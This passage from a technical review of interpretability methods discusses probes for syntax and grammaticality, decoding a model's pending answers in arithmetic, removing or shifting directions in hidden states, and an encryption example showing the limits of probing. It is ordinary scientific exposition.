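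The third result complicates this, because it suggests that when a word from the grid reappeared in an example, its new hidden state reflected the grid less faithfully. Lepori and colleagues describe this as a failure to use the earlier hidden states, but it can also be described as a failure to encode the grid at the position where the model needed it. The two descriptions are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. The claim that the model encodes the graph is therefore incomplete unless it specifies at which tokens.

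The models might also have failed to relate the examples to the list. Lepori and colleagues tested this by putting three worked tasks before the question. Each task used the same grid as the question and included a 500-word walk and three examples. The models still performed poorly.

The study also tested four closed models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Many did much better than the open models, and some had success with the one-step and two-step rules on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt listed the coordinates, which shows they were able to infer the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. The four models' hidden states are not public, so nobody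 outside the companies could check whether the grid was present in them. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these results do not establish what current systems can do.

### Syntax probes and grammatical judgements

If models relied on the syntax that probes find, we might expect models with better probe scores to judge grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the structural probe and two other syntax probes on each model. They measured grammatical judgement with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ minimally, as in "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

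Across the 32 models, a 10-point rise in the structural probe's score was associated with a rise of only 1.3 points in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The score of a probe that predicts each word's head had no relationship with BLiMP accuracy. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only anaphor agreement, as in "The girls hurt themselves", had a significant relationship with any of the syntax probes.

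Agarwal and colleagues treat even that result with caution because of a control probe. They trained it to predict how similar in meaning two words of the same part of speech are, which should have little to do with syntax, yet its score also predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. A model with generally better hidden states may do well on many probes and benchmarks without one causing the other.

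They also checked individual sentences in two hard sets on subject-verb agreement and two on questions and relative clauses, identifying the link in the syntax tree that seemed most relevant to the judgement. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of sentences for most models. If the probe is right on a share $p$ of the sentences and the model on a share $q$, and the two are unrelated, they match on a share $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. That is 50% whenever either share is one half, so the observed range is close to what we would expect if the two were unrelated.

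The evidence across models is too weak to conclude that probing does "not at all" predict performance. The regression corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, below the 0.35 needed for significance with 32 models. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. The interval would probably be wider if it accounted for the similarity between models from the same family.

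### Probes for grammaticality itself

A syntax tree is only one possible basis for a grammatical judgement, so probing for grammaticality directly might be a fairer comparison. Two studies from 2026 did this and compared the probes with the probabilities that models assign to sentences.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a mass-mean probe, whose weights are the difference between the centroids of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. This turns a distance measure into a classifier with no other training. They fitted the probe to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It clearly outperformed probes with shuffled labels on 13% of BLiMP's 67 sets for the smallest of their 25 models, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% for Qwen3-14B.

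Li and Kim then counted how often the probe and the model's probabilities each scored the grammatical sentence in a pair higher. The probe's result ranged from 13.4 points below that of the probabilities to 6.9 points above, and tended to be better in larger models. To check that the probe was not just detecting likely sentences, they fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Its average accuracy dropped by at most 3.2 points in any model.

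In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made ungrammatical sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in ordinary text, and trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states of six models. The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability on three English benchmarks, including BLiMP. They did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as a probe for grammar should. On Dutch sentence pairs, the English-trained probes picked the grammatical sentence less often than probability in all four models tested.

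On English sentence pairs, Wang and colleagues' probes did better than probability, but most of Li and Kim's did not. Wang and colleagues chose the best layer and had far more training data, while Li and Kim used the last layer and a deliberately simple probe. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. How well a probe compares with behaviour depends partly on how hard the researcher tried to build a good probe.

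Wang and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 between probe scores and sentence probabilities. This suggests that the probes detect something other than probability, but it does not show that grammaticality has no effect on the models' word predictions. Suppose every grammatical error lowers a sentence's log probability by 2, while differences in vocabulary and topic give log probabilities a standard deviation of 10. In a set with equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, grammaticality would correlate with log probability at 0.10, even though the model would assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability in every pair that differs only in the error. A better test of whether the model uses what the probe detects would check whether pairs with a larger gap in probe score also have a larger gap in log probability.

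### Reading the answer the model is about to give

If a model usually answers questions correctly, a probe can predict the correct answer by detecting what the model is about to output. The probe's success does not by itself show that the model encodes which answer is correct.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of overlap in arithmetic. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers, and recorded the last layer's hidden state as the model produced each digit. Their probes could decode both the true digit and the digit the model went on to write, which was sometimes wrong, from the same hidden state.

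Suppose a model writes 95% of the digits correctly, and a probe predicts the written digit with 99% accuracy. The probe's predictions would also match the true digit about 94% of the time, even though the probe has no information about the true digit beyond the model's own answer. A separate probe for the true digit would have to exceed that accuracy to be evidence that the model encodes more than its answer. The overlap between the two probes is hardest to avoid at the last layer, because the model computes its output from that hidden state with a weighted sum, much as a linear probe does.

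The model's mistakes are the informative cases, because a probe that only detects the answer the model is about to give will always get the true digit wrong on them, while one that detects a separate trace of the right answer can succeed. Researchers should report probe accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers. They should also compare the probe with a baseline that guesses the true digit from the model's usual errors, since many of Qwen's wrong digits were off by one.

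Representation distance raises the same problem. Wen and colleagues found that the hidden states clustered by the digit the model was about to write, forming ten clusters, with smaller groups inside each one according to the carry from the column to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14, and a carry of 1 makes 15, so the digit is 5. A model that missed the carry would write 4, and its hidden state would usually lie towards the cluster for 4. An RSA for the true digit would still give a high score on such data, because the digit the model writes is usually the true one.

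There is some evidence that Qwen's hidden states contain parts of the right calculation even when its answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues decoded the column sum and an estimate of the carry separately, checked whether they were consistent with the written digit, and used this to correct some of the model's errors. This shows that an outside program can use the information, but it doesn't explain why Qwen did not.

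### Removing a direction

Correlations between probes and behaviour cannot settle whether a model uses a property, so researchers also intervene on the hidden states. One approach is to remove the property and see what happens to the output. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the weight vector of a linear probe, the following step removes everything the hidden state contains along that direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}$$

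The probe now gives every hidden state the same score. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes do no better than the baseline. The researcher then puts the altered hidden states back into the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues named this approach in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). Lasri and colleagues followed the same logic when they erased grammatical number from BERT.

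If removing a property's direction makes the output worse, the model may have used the property, but the removal may also have damaged something else. Suppose a model encodes grammatical number along (1, 0) and whether a noun is a living thing along (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first direction turns the second into (0, 0.8), so the distinction between living and non-living things shrinks by a fifth, and that loss could change the output. Nouns for living things might also be plural more often in the test sentences, and the probe's direction would then mix the two properties. Removing as many random directions controls for general damage, but not for damage to a correlated feature. To check for that, the researcher has to test whether probes for other properties still work and whether the output changes only where grammatical number matters.

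If the output stays the same after a property is removed from a representation, the model may still have used that property. The model could have a second copy in a non-linear form, or at another token, as seems to happen with a noun's number in BERT's last layers.

### Moving a hidden state

The other approach is to change the property to a different value, which allows a more specific prediction. If a researcher shifts the representation of "dogs" from plural to singular, a model that uses this information should switch from "are" to "is". General damage is unlikely to produce exactly that change.

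Park and colleagues ran such a test on their graphs. They replaced the coordinates of a walk's last word along the two main directions of variation with those of another word, the target. If the model uses these coordinates to track its position in the graph, it should then predict a neighbour of the target. The table shows how often its top prediction was such a neighbour, averaged over 1,000 walks and all possible targets.

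| Intervention | Ring (%) | Square grid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 17 |
| Random vector | 17 | 16 |
| Two main directions | 61 | 57 |
| Three main directions | 77 | 68 |

The first row is above zero because two words can share a neighbour. Changing two coordinates more than triples the success rate, so these directions affect the model's predictions. Park and colleagues call the causal role partial because the predictions often did not change in line with the move.

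It is harder to say what the coordinates represent. Each word has its own place in the plot, so moving a hidden state to the place of "bird" may cause the later layers to treat the current word as "bird". The model could then copy whatever followed "bird" earlier in the walk, which would not require a map. The result does show that the layout has an effect during an ordinary walk, which is compatible with Lepori and colleagues' finding that models have difficulty using it for a later task.

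How far an intervention moves a hidden state also matters. A Euclidean intervention adds a fixed vector, while an angular one rotates the hidden state towards a direction and keeps its length. Because each block rescales its input, the same added vector has less effect on a longer hidden state. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles rotates a hidden state of length 10 by 27 degrees, but one of length 44 by only 6.5 degrees. A weak effect in the later layers, where hidden states are longer, could therefore be due to the smaller rotation rather than to the property mattering less there. Rotating by the same angle in every layer makes the layers easier to compare, although that angle may still be a large change for one layer and a normal one for another.

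Shifting a hidden state by a large amount can produce one that the model would never compute by itself, and later layers may then respond in ways unrelated to normal processing. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) found that altering the information identified by a syntax probe could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes. The safest evidence comes from shifts no larger than the natural difference between the classes, with random shifts of the same size as a control.

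### Computing on encrypted numbers

A model could in principle use a property that neither a linear probe nor a measure of representation distance detects. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this in *Representation biases* with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simple version encrypts single-digit numbers by adding a random secret digit to each and keeping only the last digit of the result. If the secrets are 8 and 5, the number 3 becomes 1 (from 11) and the number 4 becomes 9. A computer that has only the encrypted digits adds them and gets 0 (from 10). The secrets add up to 3 (from 13). Subtracting 3 from 0 gives −3, and adding 10 gives 7, the correct sum of 3 and 4.

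Because every problem uses new secrets, a 3 or a 4 is equally likely to be encrypted as any digit. The computer still adds the numbers without error, but a probe on the encrypted digits cannot beat 10% accuracy, whatever its size or training data. Representational similarity analysis cannot distinguish the digits either, because two encrypted 3s are on average as far apart as an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 4.

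If the hidden state also contained the secrets, the digits could be decoded in principle, but not easily. If the digits were only zeros and ones, the encrypted value and its secret would form the exclusive-or layout described earlier, which logistic regression cannot decode. Practical encryption schemes are far harder to decode. The encrypted number may fully determine the original, so their mutual information is maximal, but no known method can recover the original in a reasonable time without the key. Some of these schemes allow both addition and multiplication, which is enough for any calculation.

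Nothing suggests that ordinary training makes language models encrypt their hidden states. A model also has to turn its answer into word probabilities with a weighted sum, so at least the answer must be in a readable form by the last layer. Still, the example shows that a model could use information even if its hidden states have no readable structure. An intervention would reveal this use, because changing the encrypted 1 to a 2 would change the final answer from 7 to 8.
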